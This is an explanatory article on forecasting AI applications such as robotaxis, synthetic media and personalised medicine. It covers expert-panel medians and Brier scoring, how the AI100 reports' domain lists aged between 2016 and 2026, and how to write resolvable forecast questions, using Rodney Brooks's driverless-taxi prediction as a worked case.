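# Forecasting AI applications: self-driving cars, synthetic media, personalised medicine and the problem of a changing list

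## What it means to forecast an AI application

Forecasting an AI application means estimating, as a number, how far a practical use of artificial intelligence will have progressed by a given date. For example, a forecaster might estimate what share of taxi rides software will drive in 2030, or how many new medicines will be discovered through AI. Forecasters use trends in published figures, expert judgement, or both. Governments, companies and researchers use the results to plan, so they need to know what each number refers to.

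*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from an estimated 0.27% at the end of 2024. The median expert also gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics and offered a million dollars for a solution to each.

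The first figure is an estimate of a quantity. After 2030, someone can count the trips, find that the share was 4% or 35%, and calculate how many percentage points the forecast was off. The second figure is a probability. It expresses how confident the panel was that AI would help to solve one of the problems by the deadline, which will either happen or not. It would be a mistake to read the ride-hailing forecast as a one-in-five chance of robotaxis, because the panel took some robotaxi trips for granted and was estimating their share.

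### Why there is no single thing to forecast

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) names two particular difficulties of the field. Progress in AI is hard to measure, and AI applications range very widely and change constantly. The paper's examples of that range are self-driving cars, synthetic media and personalised medicine.

Their reason rests on the economic concept of a general-purpose technology, which most of the economy uses and which prompts further inventions. Electricity is an example, and biotechnology and nanotechnology arguably qualify too. They argued that AI differs because many of its subfields could each independently have an effect on that scale, and each subfield splits again into targets worth forecasting separately. Most forecasts therefore concern a subdomain rather than AI as a whole. The list of applications keeps changing because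 the inventions that a general-purpose technology prompts include uses nobody had thought to track.

In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. They had one game, thirty years of data and a rating scale that players already accepted. No such scale exists for personalised medicine, and an application that appeared last year has no thirty-year record to extend. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that most forecasts of machine intelligence in general turned out poorly because their targets were so much less specific than a chess rating.

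The main product of their paper was a research agenda, drawn up through a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The facilitators invited 32 experts, 15 took part, and 12 of those rated a list of research questions from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility. The experts rated how to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, with a mean of 4.62. The question closest to the changing list asked which new applications and services new AI technologies would make possible. The experts thought it less pressing than most and unusually hard to answer, scoring it 3.41 for importance and 2.49 for feasibility, against averages of 3.83 and 3.35 across all questions. However, only nine people scored it, and the facilitators warned that a poor score did not make a question unimportant.

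### The three example domains

An application domain is an area in which AI does a recognisable job, such as driving a taxi or designing a drug. The three domains from the 2020 agenda differ in what a forecaster can count.

Of these applications, self-driving cars are the easiest to count, because companies report paid trips. The relevant grade of automation is Level 4 on the scale published by SAE International, an engineering society. A Level 4 car needs no human to take over within stated limits of place and conditions. In May 2025, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was the only firm selling rides in such cars to US ride-hailing customers.

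Synthetic media means pictures, video, speech, music and text that AI generates or alters. The term covers deepfakes (convincing false recordings of real people) and cloned voices, but also advertising images, dubbed films and songs that nobody regards as deceptive. No complete record of synthetic media exists, so forecasters often predict its quality instead of its quantity. Murphy and colleagues, for example, gave their panel scenarios in which AI produces a three-minute song that listeners would judge equal to a major label's release, or a Grammy-worthy album.

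Personalised medicine uses genes, scans and health records to fit prevention, diagnosis or treatment to the individual patient. It includes tests that match a drug to the mutations in a tumour, predictions of a person's disease risk, and therapies made in a laboratory for a single patient. AI drug discovery overlaps only partly with personalised medicine, since millions of people may take the same dose of a drug that AI helped to find. The panel's drug question is nevertheless about AI drug discovery, and the median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 25% of the sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040.

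### Capability, deployment and adoption

In any one domain, "progress" can mean capability, deployment or adoption. Capability is what a system can do in a test or demonstration. Deployment is real use of the system, with whatever permission, equipment and staff that needs. Adoption is the share of possible users or uses that a deployed system has reached.

An AI capability can exist before it is available or adopted, as a recent case in mathematics shows. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, by showing that the equations describing how fluids flow can break down, with the speed becoming infinite at a point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents took 88 hours, and that another model spent 17 more translating the proof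 into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. An OpenAI researcher estimated that the computing cost several million dollars. The result demonstrated the capability, but the model was not available to the public, so ordinary mathematicians could not adopt it.

Other models, some of them on general release, had been producing proofs across many areas of mathematics all summer. A forecast about "AI in mathematics" could therefore have been right or wrong in September 2026 depending on which model and which of the three measures the forecaster meant. Murphy and colleagues guard against this by sorting their questions into inputs, capabilities, adoption, impacts and broad scenarios. The prize problem is a capability question, and the ride-hailing share is an adoption question. Several of their experts expected adoption to lag well behind capabilities. One pointed out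 that when most steps of a process speed up, any step that doesn't becomes a worse bottleneck, and guessed that the economy has thousands of these bottlenecks that nobody can see yet.

### The panel behind the two forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run about once a month since June 2025. Its first three rounds included 339 experts: 119 from AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. They also included 60 superforecasters, who were selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute plans to continue the survey for at least three years. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth round, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026.

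Each round poses five or six questions. The panellists see background information, past figures where they exist, and the rules for deciding the answer. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, with extra prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. This process is much more careful than most earlier surveys of AI researchers, and the time people spent reflects that. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

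A longitudinal survey asks the same people again, so it can show whether they have changed their minds, which separate surveys of different people cannot. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its first round about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale of technological impact that runs up to 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that repeated questioning may also help to identify which experts respond best to new evidence.

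The panel's respondents were not representative of the people invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while the share of staff from the leading AI laboratories fell from 18% to 8%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the main results barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting can only correct for recorded traits. The Forecasting Research Institute also had to revise its launch report after readers found an error connected with a question that asked panellists to predict the panel's own later verdict, as the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records.

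### Medians, quantiles and base rates

An individual's median forecast is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. A group's median forecast is the middle one when its members' forecasts are ranked, so "the median expert" may be a different person on every question. The median also depends on which group is quoted. On ride-hailing, the superforecasters' median was 8%, less than half the experts'.

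A median doesn't show how unsure a forecaster is, so LEAP also asks for other quantiles. A forecaster's 25th percentile is the value they think the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below, and their 75th percentile is the value they think it has a one-in-four chance of exceeding. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the experts' typical answers were 9% for the 25th percentile, 18% for the median and 28% for the 75th percentile. Quantiles also give probabilities of events, since a 25th percentile of 9% means a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%.

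That range describes a typical expert's uncertainty. Disagreement between experts was about as large on this question, with a quarter putting their median at 9% or lower and a quarter putting it at 30% or higher. The 18% figure alone doesn't show the uncertainty or the disagreement. When Murphy and colleagues combined all the individual distributions into one, individual uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance and disagreement for 47%.

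A base rate is how often, or how fast, similar things have happened before, and the reference class is the set of past cases from which the forecaster takes it. By July 2025 mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years, a rate of 0.04 a year. If solutions arrive at a steady rate, the chance of at least one more within five years is

1 − e^(−0.04 × 5) ≈ 0.18,

or 18%. This lands close to the panel's 20%, but the agreement should not impress anyone much. The calculation counts solutions by anybody, with or without AI. The narrower class of prize problems that AI had helped to solve was empty at the time and gives a base rate of zero. A forecaster had to decide how far the rapid improvement of AI in mathematics made either history a poor guide, and no formula settles that.

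For a quantity, the base rate is usually a growth rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster starts from a robotaxi share of 2.2% in 2027, assumes that it roughly doubles every year, and reaches 17.3% in 2030.

### The Brier score

The usual way to mark a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

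Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Somebody who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

The experts made the prize-problem forecasts between 18 August and 15 September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The Navier–Stokes result came about a year later. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of a second prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's model Claude. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) puts the proof's Lean code at 17 million lines. The outcome therefore counts as 1, and the panel's median forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If 2030 had ended with no such solution, the same forecast would have scored 0.04. The middle half of the experts answered between 10% and 50%, which gives scores from 0.81 to 0.25.

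LEAP can attach money to this score because honesty is the best policy under it. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability b but reports p. The score to expect is then

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b).

The last term does not depend on p, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting p = b, which makes the first term zero. Moving the answer towards colleagues' views, or exaggerating it for effect, makes the expected score worse.

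A score of 0.64 is poor, but 20% may still have been a reasonable forecast in the summer of 2025. Events to which a good forecaster gives 20% should happen one time in five, and this may have been one of them. Only an average over many questions can distinguish bad luck from bad judgement, and the questions must not all depend on the same surprise, as a batch of questions about AI and mathematics in 2026 would have done.

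The ride-hailing forecast needs a different scoring rule because its outcome will be a percentage rather than a yes or no. For such questions, LEAP scores each quantile by its distance from the result, with a penalty that can depend on the direction of the error. It penalises each point of overestimation three times as heavily as a point of underestimation at the 25th percentile, reverses that ratio at the 75th, and penalises both equally at the median.

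## Choosing which applications to follow when the list keeps changing

A forecaster who wants to follow AI applications first needs a list of them, because people rarely collect figures on a use that nobody has named. Such a list quickly goes out of date, as the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), hosted by Stanford University, shows. A panel of experts assesses the field for the study every five years, so its reports of 2016, 2021 and 2026 record what well-informed people thought worth following at each date.

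### Four ways to divide the uses of AI

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the committee that planned AI100's first study considered surveying AI's subfields, examining a single technology such as machine learning, or studying areas of application such as healthcare. It instead chose the theme of life in a typical North American city in 2030. The 17 panel members then picked eight "domains", meaning sectors of the economy and society.

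The count of AI applications depends on how they are classified. Software that helps a radiologist look for tumours could be classified by sector as healthcare, by work task as reading scans, by technique as deep learning, or by product under the vendor's name for it. Deep learning trains many-layered networks of simple computing units on examples.

Grouping applications by sector shows which obstacles they share. The 2016 panel found that the main difficulty in transport and home robots was reliable hardware, while in healthcare and education it was working smoothly with human experts. Sectors are less useful for tracking AI that writes software, which has no obvious sector because banks, hospitals and carmakers all employ programmers. The panel's eight domains also overlap. A robotaxi belongs under transportation, but the panel counted the replacement of taxi drivers under employment, so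 adding up the two headings would count the same car twice.

For work tasks, the standard list is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks that make up each occupation. Anthropic has used it to sort conversations with its model Claude, which shows which parts of a job people bring to AI. This detail matters because AI often takes over part of a job first. In 2016 most of a lawyer's work was not automated, but AI100 noted that software already did some of what first-year lawyers used to do. A list of paid tasks leaves out whatever people do with AI for themselves, such as talking to it for company. Forecasters who work from tasks can also confuse capability with adoption, since a job that is susceptible to automation may stay with people for a long time. The best-known example, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite, is Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's projection that 47% of jobs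 were susceptible to automation in the coming decades.

Patent offices sort inventions partly by technique. The European and US offices share a scheme called the Cooperative Patent Classification, which has a class for computing based on specific computational models, including neural networks. It has other classes for healthcare software and vehicle control, and an examiner can give one invention several codes. Tracking techniques reveals advances that affect many uses at once, as when deep learning improved object recognition in both street scenes and medical scans. However, a patent doesn't show that anyone uses the invention, and offices normally publish patent applications 18 months after filing.

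Products are the easiest thing to count, but the counts are the hardest to interpret. By 2016 iRobot had sold about sixteen million Roomba vacuum cleaners. The first model had 512 bytes of working memory and, in the panel's account, did nothing more intelligent than avoid falling down stairs. Later models built a three-dimensional model of the house as they cleaned. The sales figure combines all of these models. The number of people who use a general chat assistant is hard to interpret for the same reason, because it combines uses as different as homework, legal questions and loneliness.

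For most forecasts, it is best to list applications by the job the AI does, and to record the sector, task, technique and product beside each one. "Driving a taxi" remains a meaningful entry even if the technique changes or a company goes bankrupt. The extra labels let the forecaster find every entry that depends on the same technique or firm.

### What the 2016 panel expected by 2030

The panel's forecasts came with few numbers, and several depended on funding or public trust.

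| Domain | What the 2016 panel expected in a North American city by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Transportation | Self-driving cars are commonplace and city-dwellers own fewer cars; passenger travel by flying quadcopter is not common |
| Home and service robots | Specialised robots deliver packages, clean offices and improve security; cost keeps commercial uses narrow |
| Healthcare | AI sorts scans by urgency or gives a second check; radiology is probably not fully automated |
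| Education | Intelligent tutors and online courses spread, alongside human teachers |
| Low-resource communities | With targeted funding, AI helps agencies with problems such as finding children at risk of lead poisoning |
| Public safety and security | Cities rely heavily on AI for surveillance cameras, drones and predictive policing |
| Employment and workplace | AI gradually enters almost all sectors, at first replacing tasks more than whole jobs |
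| Entertainment | Entertainment is more interactive and personal, people talk to the systems, and amateurs make better films and music |

The deadline is still four years away, so most of these forecasts remain open. They also vary in how easily they could be proved wrong. A city with fully automated radiology before the deadline would count against the healthcare forecast. The forecast for low-resource communities is mainly a statement of what AI could do if funders paid for it, so almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

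The panel left out military uses because it had chosen to study city life. Ten years later, its successors concluded that military AI had gone from hypothetical to a transformative force in active conflicts, according to Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. Scoring the omission as a failed forecast would be unfair, but it shows why a list should state its exclusions, since a reader who saw only the eight headings might have taken them for the whole of AI.

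### Testing the 2016 list against four uses in 2026

Coding agents, general chat assistants, companionship and mathematics are prominent uses of AI in 2026. None had its own heading in 2016, but a list can still cover a use by describing it under another heading.

The list did not include coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little supervision. The education chapter covers robots that teach children to program, tutoring software for programming, and automatic grading of programming assignments, all of which involve a person learning to write code. The employment chapter names radiologists, truck drivers and gardeners as workers whom AI might affect before long. It also describes AI as "creeping into" professional services, a category that could include programming, but that remark is too general to build a coding indicator from.

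The panel expected conversation with machines to improve and discussed it under several headings. Doctors would have assistants capable of free-form dialogue, students already had a physics tutor that conversed, and people would speak to their entertainment systems. It did not describe one general chat assistant doing all of this for the same person.

Companionship was the best anticipated of the four, although it too was scattered across chapters. Under home robots, the panel reported that more than half a dozen start-ups were concentrating mainly on social interaction. Under healthcare, it discussed social agents for elderly people. The education chapter mentioned autistic children who had benefited from interacting with AI, and the entertainment chapter predicted systems with "emotion, empathy". The panel expected most of these companions to have bodies, so a forecaster who followed sales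 of companion robots would have missed people confiding in a chatbot on their phones.

The panel's domains included AI for teaching mathematics, such as the Carnegie Cognitive Tutor, which gave US high-school students hints when they were stuck, but not AI for mathematical research. In its survey of research trends, the panel listed theorem proving among the older methods that were losing attention to learning from data. It expected some traditional methods to return once people ran into the limits of deep learning. The Navier–Stokes proof fits that expectation fairly well, since it combined AI agents with formal proof checking.

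Two of the four uses were therefore scattered and two were missing. The test is harsh, since the uses were chosen because they grew. It can reveal omissions, but it doesn't count headings such as healthcare and transportation, which a forecaster would still want today. Mathematical research was also far from everyday city life, but the absence of coding is harder to excuse, since programmers work in every North American city and the panel had a chapter on employment.

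The panel openly stated an assumption that explains much of the result. It found no "general purpose" AI and wrote that each application required years of focused research and its own careful construction. If that had stayed true, there would have been years of warning before each new application appeared, and a list of eight sectors would have been a reasonable way to track new ones.

### What changed in 2021 and 2026

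The 2021 panel organised its report around standing questions that later panels are meant to answer again. AI100's *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?* has headings for language processing, computer vision, games, robotics, mobility, health, finance and recommender systems. The first two are techniques and most of the others are uses. Finance and recommender systems now have their own headings, whereas in 2016 finance appeared chiefly as fraud detection under public safety, and recommendation as a feature of entertainment. Education, entertainment and public safety no longer have headings in this part of the report.

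Early signs of what followed appeared under the new headings, but in places where a forecaster could easily overlook them. Under language processing, the panel wrote that several models could produce news stories, poems, fiction "and even computer code". Chatbots appeared in a list of applications a paragraph later. This part of the report did not mention AI for mathematics. In it, the later panel also corrected the first panel on self-driving cars, noting that the optimistic predictions of five years earlier had not come true.

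Some of the change reflected what readers wanted to know. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021), Michael Littman, who chaired the 2021 panel, described a shift in public conversation from excitement about AI to concern about its fair and ethical use. A list for studying fairness emphasises lending and face recognition even if other uses are growing faster.

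The third report came out on 10 November 2026. Its panel named the creative industries, mathematics and software development as fields that AI was already transforming and that people had believed were beyond its reach. The panel added that few people had predicted AI's present position even five years earlier. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the panel, gave a talk on the report the following week. Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), said the talk would discuss why insiders in 2021 had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. The transformer is the neural-network design behind modern language models, and scaling means training it with more data and computing power. On that account, the insiders already had the right technique but misjudged how many jobs it would learn to do.

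The 2026 panel wrote, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it," as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*.

### Why a list stops working

Sometimes a use appears that nobody had listed. The 2016 entertainment chapter described how amateurs might make films and music with AI, but did not mention forged recordings of real people. The word "deepfake" came into circulation in late 2017. By 2021 AI100 was describing the use of deepfakes in identity theft and in fake sexual images of real victims. One of the 2026 panel's twelve main findings was that AI-generated pictures, sound and video had ended a century-old assumption that recordings are inherently trustworthy.

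A successful use can also vanish from the list because people stop calling it AI. AI100 calls this the "AI effect" and gives chess as an example. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics dismissed it as brute force rather than real intelligence, and its builders' detailed 2002 paper never uses the word "intelligent". The AI effect can also distort surveys. The 2016 report counts route planning and spam filtering as AI, but many people who rely on them every day would probably say they don't use AI. A forecaster who counts only what people call AI may therefore record a decline in a use that is still growing.

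A third cause is that one model now does many jobs. The 2021 panel credited language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, with supporting translation, writing aids and chatbots. By November 2026, Wooldridge was describing powerful general-purpose tools as an everyday reality that had been speculation in 2021. A single release can change a dozen entries on the list on the same day, and the developer's total number of users no longer shows which entry is growing. Dividing that total by application requires looking at what people ask the model to do, which usually only the developer can see.

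A company may stop publishing the figure that a forecaster relies on. OpenAI disclosed in 2020 that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. In March 2023, its technical report on GPT-4 gave neither the model's size nor the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. Forecasters tracking model size then had to rely on outside estimates. Companies are at least as likely to stop publishing figures on applications, because they have more reason to announce customer numbers in a good quarter than in a bad one. A missing figure may therefore be a sign of slower growth, and a forecaster who extrapolates from the last published number is likely to guess too high.

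### What can be counted in the three example domains

These problems affect the three example domains to very different degrees. For self-driving cars, operators such as Waymo announce paid trips, and the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers, publishes data that these companies must file each quarter. For synthetic media, one of the few regular counts comes from Deezer, a French music-streaming service that uses detection software to estimate how many of its new songs are AI-generated. For medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of AI-enabled medical devices that it has authorised for sale.

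| Domain | What is counted | Who publishes it | How late | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Paid trips without a human driver | Operators; the California regulator | Operators choose their moment; California's data follow the end of each quarter | Operators that stay silent outside California; the human-driven trips needed to work out a share |
| Synthetic media | New songs on one service that software identifies as AI-generated | Deezer | No fixed timetable | Songs the software fails to detect; other services; pictures, video, speech and text |
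| Personalised medicine | AI-enabled devices authorised for sale | The FDA | Updates follow authorisation, at irregular intervals | Whether hospitals use a device; uses that need no device authorisation; drugs that AI helped to find |

Only the first row comes close to measuring adoption, but its trip count is only a numerator. Scoring the 20% forecast for 2030 also requires a count of the rides that human drivers give. The Deezer figure measures supply, because a song that nobody plays counts as much as a hit. The FDA's list records permission, which does not guarantee use. It also includes devices that are not personalised medicine, such as those that read every patient's scan in the same way.

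Annual surveys of the field fill some of the gaps. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), part of a yearly series of statistics that began within AI100, has chapters on science, medicine and education but none devoted to transport or entertainment. A forecaster of robotaxis or synthetic media therefore has to search the other chapters or go to the companies.

These differences should affect how much detail a forecaster attempts. A forecaster can predict robotaxi trips for each year and perhaps each city. No available count covers all of "personalised medicine", so it is better to replace it with narrower entries that each have their own data source, such as tests that match cancer drugs to tumours. Synthetic media also needs to be divided, by medium and by platform, because no complete record of it exists.

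### A procedure for keeping the list

A workable list has a main part for uses that the forecaster puts numbers on, and a watch list for uses that are real but not yet measurable. The thresholds below are matters of judgement, but the forecaster should write them down before a particular use gives them a reason to prefer one answer.

An application joins the watch list once someone has credibly demonstrated it. It moves to the main list when people other than its developers use it for real work or leisure and some source has published a comparable figure at least twice. Under this rule, AI that writes code would have joined the watch list by 2021, when the second AI100 panel noted the capability. Mathematical research would have stayed on the watch list longer, because striking individual proofs appeared before anyone regularly counted how many mathematicians used AI.

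Forecasters should track several indicators for each new application on the list. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, tracked many properties of computer chips, including the cost per transistor, the number of pins and the speed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that he saw only after several years that the number of transistors per chip followed a neat curve, later known as Moore's law. He could not have known at the start which series to keep. Among twenty series, however, one may look smooth by chance, so the forecaster should test the chosen series on data that arrive after the choice.

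An entry leaves the main list when no new figures have appeared for a year and no substitute exists, or when its outcome no longer matters to anyone's decisions. It should not leave because people have stopped calling it AI, or because progress has disappointed, since dropping failures would make AI applications look more successful than they were. Forecasts already made stay on record and still count towards the forecaster's score. When an entry splits, the forecaster keeps tracking the old total alongside the new parts so that the trend stays continuous. AI100 preserved its record in 2021 by publishing an annotated version of Stone, Brooks and colleagues' *Section II* (2016), the part of the first report that contains the eight domains.

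Some forecast questions ask which use will come first, for example which will take up the most working hours in 2030. The probabilities of the possible answers must add up to 100%, and part of that total belongs to uses that nobody has named. The test above gives a rough starting point. Two of the four uses were missing from a list ten years old, a share of 50%. If lists lose coverage at a steady rate, the share missing after t years is

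1 − (1 − 0.5)^(t/10),

which gives about 24% after four years. Four uses chosen because they grew are weak evidence, and the true share is probably lower. Starting from a ten-year share of 25% gives about 11% after four years, so a reserve of 15% would be reasonable.

To reserve 15% for uses not on the list, the forecaster multiplies every other probability by 0.85. Suppose the original answers were 50% for coding, 30% for general assistance and 20% for all other listed uses. They become 42.5%, 25.5% and 17%. When a new use appears, the forecaster takes its probability from the reserve first. The reserve counts as the correct answer only if the use that came first fits no description on the list, as worded on the day of the forecast. A question about a single entry, such as the robotaxi share of rides, needs no reserve because its possible answers already cover every outcome.

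The list also needs to be reviewed on a fixed schedule. Computer code went from an aside in 2021 to a headline finding in 2026, so five years between reviews is too long. A review every six months would suit a field that moves this fast, with an extra one whenever a major general-purpose model comes out or a source stops publishing. At each review, the forecaster checks whether any uses on the watch list now have figures, looks for figures that have disappeared, and resets the reserve for the time left before the deadline.

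## Defining the event so that a forecast can be settled

An entry on a list of applications, such as "driving a taxi", has to be rewritten as a forecast question before it can turn out true or false. A forecast question states exactly what the forecast is about, by what date and on what measure. It also needs resolution criteria, which are the rules and data source used to determine the outcome. A complete question has seven parts: a term, a threshold, a place, a period, a data source, a judge, and a fallback in case the source disappears.

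### Turning a vague claim into a question

In 2031, almost anyone could defend or attack the claim that self-driving cars will be common by 2030, because each part of it is vague or missing.

A forecast about self-driving cars must first define "self-driving car". The term could mean a family car that steers on the motorway while its owner watches, or a taxi with nobody in the front seats. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, describes a case in between, the taxi service that Tesla started in Austin, Texas, in 2025 with a safety employee in the front passenger seat. A narrower forecast excludes that service: "Paid taxi trips with no driver or company employee in the car will be common by 2030."

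"Common" has to be defined by a number. A share of all ride-hailing trips would come closest to the ordinary meaning, and LEAP asked for that share, but Murphy and colleagues found no official figures for it and had to estimate the starting point themselves. A count of trips is easier to check, and most people would accept twenty million trips in three months, roughly one for every two people in California, as common.

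California is a sensible place to ask about because its Public Utilities Commission publishes quarterly trip data. But the result might not hold for the rest of the country, since robotaxis could become common in Los Angeles and remain absent from Ohio. A national question would avoid that problem but would depend on what companies chose to announce.

"By 2030" could refer to the start of the year, the end of it or the year as a whole. The difference is large for anything that grows quickly. If trips double over a year at a steady pace, the last quarter's share of the year's trips is

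2 − 2^0.75 ≈ 0.32,

or 32%, which is 27% more than an average quarter. The question should therefore name the months.

A forecast question needs to specify which release of the data will settle it, as well as the publisher, because publishers revise their figures. LEAP's panellists saw a study's estimate that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, but a later version of the same study implied about 4.1%. The median expert's forecast of 18% for 2030 thus went from nine times the baseline to about four times, although the experts had not changed their forecasts. Specifying the first complete figures that the Commission publishes prevents a similar problem.

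Someone also has to read the figures and rule on unclear cases, preferably someone who made no forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute is the judge for LEAP's robotaxi question. If company reports are insufficient, it must consult at least three experts from outside the panel.

A question's fallback rules deserve as much care as the rest of its definition. LEAP's question about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has two good ones. If the developer, Epoch AI, changes the problems, the institute will pay for a test on the version from April 2025. If nobody has reported a score in the final year, perhaps because models already exceed 90%, outside experts help to decide. The second rule is useful because people stop running a test once it becomes easy.

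Put together, the claim becomes:

> Between 1 October and 31 December 2030, will companies provide at least 20 million paid passenger trips in California with no driver or company employee in the vehicle? Remote staff may send the vehicle guidance but may not steer, brake or accelerate it. The answer will be based on the first complete figures from the California Public Utilities Commission, and a named judge, who made no forecast, will rule on unclear cases. If the Commission has published nothing by 30 June 2031, the judge will add up the operators' own figures. If those are incomplete, three transport researchers, who also made no forecast, will decide by majority.

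On a yes-or-no question, 2 million trips and 19 million trips give the same answer. A forecaster who cares about the difference can drop the threshold and ask for the number of trips, without changing the rest of the question.

The sentence about remote staff may look fussy, but its absence from an earlier prediction made that prediction very hard to score.

### Brooks's prediction and Waymo's taxis

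On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. One was that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off locations, even in only part of the city, before 2032.

Seven years later he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He did not mark the prediction as wrong. He had added a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that appear to match a prediction but rely on people whose role the companies do not disclose.

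Brooks's main argument is about the remote staff whom Waymo's cars can call on when they meet a situation they cannot handle. He writes that in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that went where its passengers told it "with no further human control inputs", which implied Level 4. The companies do not publish how often the cars call on remote staff, but Brooks says people believe it happens every few miles.

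Brooks may have seen a Waymo get remote help in November 2025. Outside his house, an empty car tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a long load sticking out, and he blocked the car on foot. It eventually turned partway, paused and drove off uphill. Brooks inferred that a remote worker had shown it where on the road to go.

Brooks saw a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 as stronger proof that Waymo's service needs a lot of human help. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. The company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a backlog of these requests delayed some responses and added to congestion.

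The reply to Brooks depends on what Level 4 means. SAE International sets out six levels in its standard J3016:

| Level | Name | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | A person drives; the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The system steers or controls speed, and a person does the rest |
| 2 | Partial automation | The system steers and controls speed while a person supervises constantly |
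| 3 | Conditional automation | The system drives within set limits; a person must take over on request |
| 4 | High automation | The system drives within set limits and, if it cannot continue, reduces the risk by itself, for instance by stopping |
| 5 | Full automation | The system drives wherever and whenever a typical human driver could |

The April 2021 edition of J3016 separates remote driving from remote assistance. In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. In remote assistance, a distant person gives information or advice so that a car can continue its trip when it meets something it cannot handle, but the automated system still does all the driving. The standard gives the example of a Level 4 vehicle that meets unexpected roadworks and receives a new path from a remote human. This is almost exactly what Brooks thinks happened on his street.

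The standard also sets no limit on how often a car may receive remote assistance. Such assistance is therefore compatible with Level 4 however often a car uses it, and Brooks is wrong to say that it falls short. He comes close to SAE's distinction himself when he grants that high-level commands differ from a driver taking the wheel in real time.

However, he wrote "driverless" in his prediction, not "Level 4", so he could fairly have meant a taxi that needs no human help at all. He did not invent this standard to protect himself. In January 2024 he refused to count Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, as fulfilling a different prediction, that a simpler driverless service would arrive no earlier than 2021. Cruise's service came after that date, so counting it would not have made that prediction wrong.

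Brooks has a better defence in the words "arbitrary pick and drop off locations". He took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and complains that the company chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his house. His 2018 comparison was with what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do. But he never specified how far a passenger could have to walk before a location no longer counted as arbitrary.

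A neutral judge would probably have marked the prediction wrong, because most readers in 2018 would have taken "driverless" to mean that nobody drives. But the judge would have had to guess at this meaning, and Brooks was the only judge named. To his credit, he has kept the original wording and published the evidence against himself.

Remote assistance matters more for costs than for the definition of "driverless". A company that needs many remote workers saves less on wages and may expand more slowly. In March 2025 Brooks predicted that the rate of human intervention would be the key metric for self-driving cars over the following decade. Forecasting that rate is more useful than forecasting whether cars will be "driverless", but nobody can settle such a forecast until companies publish the rate.

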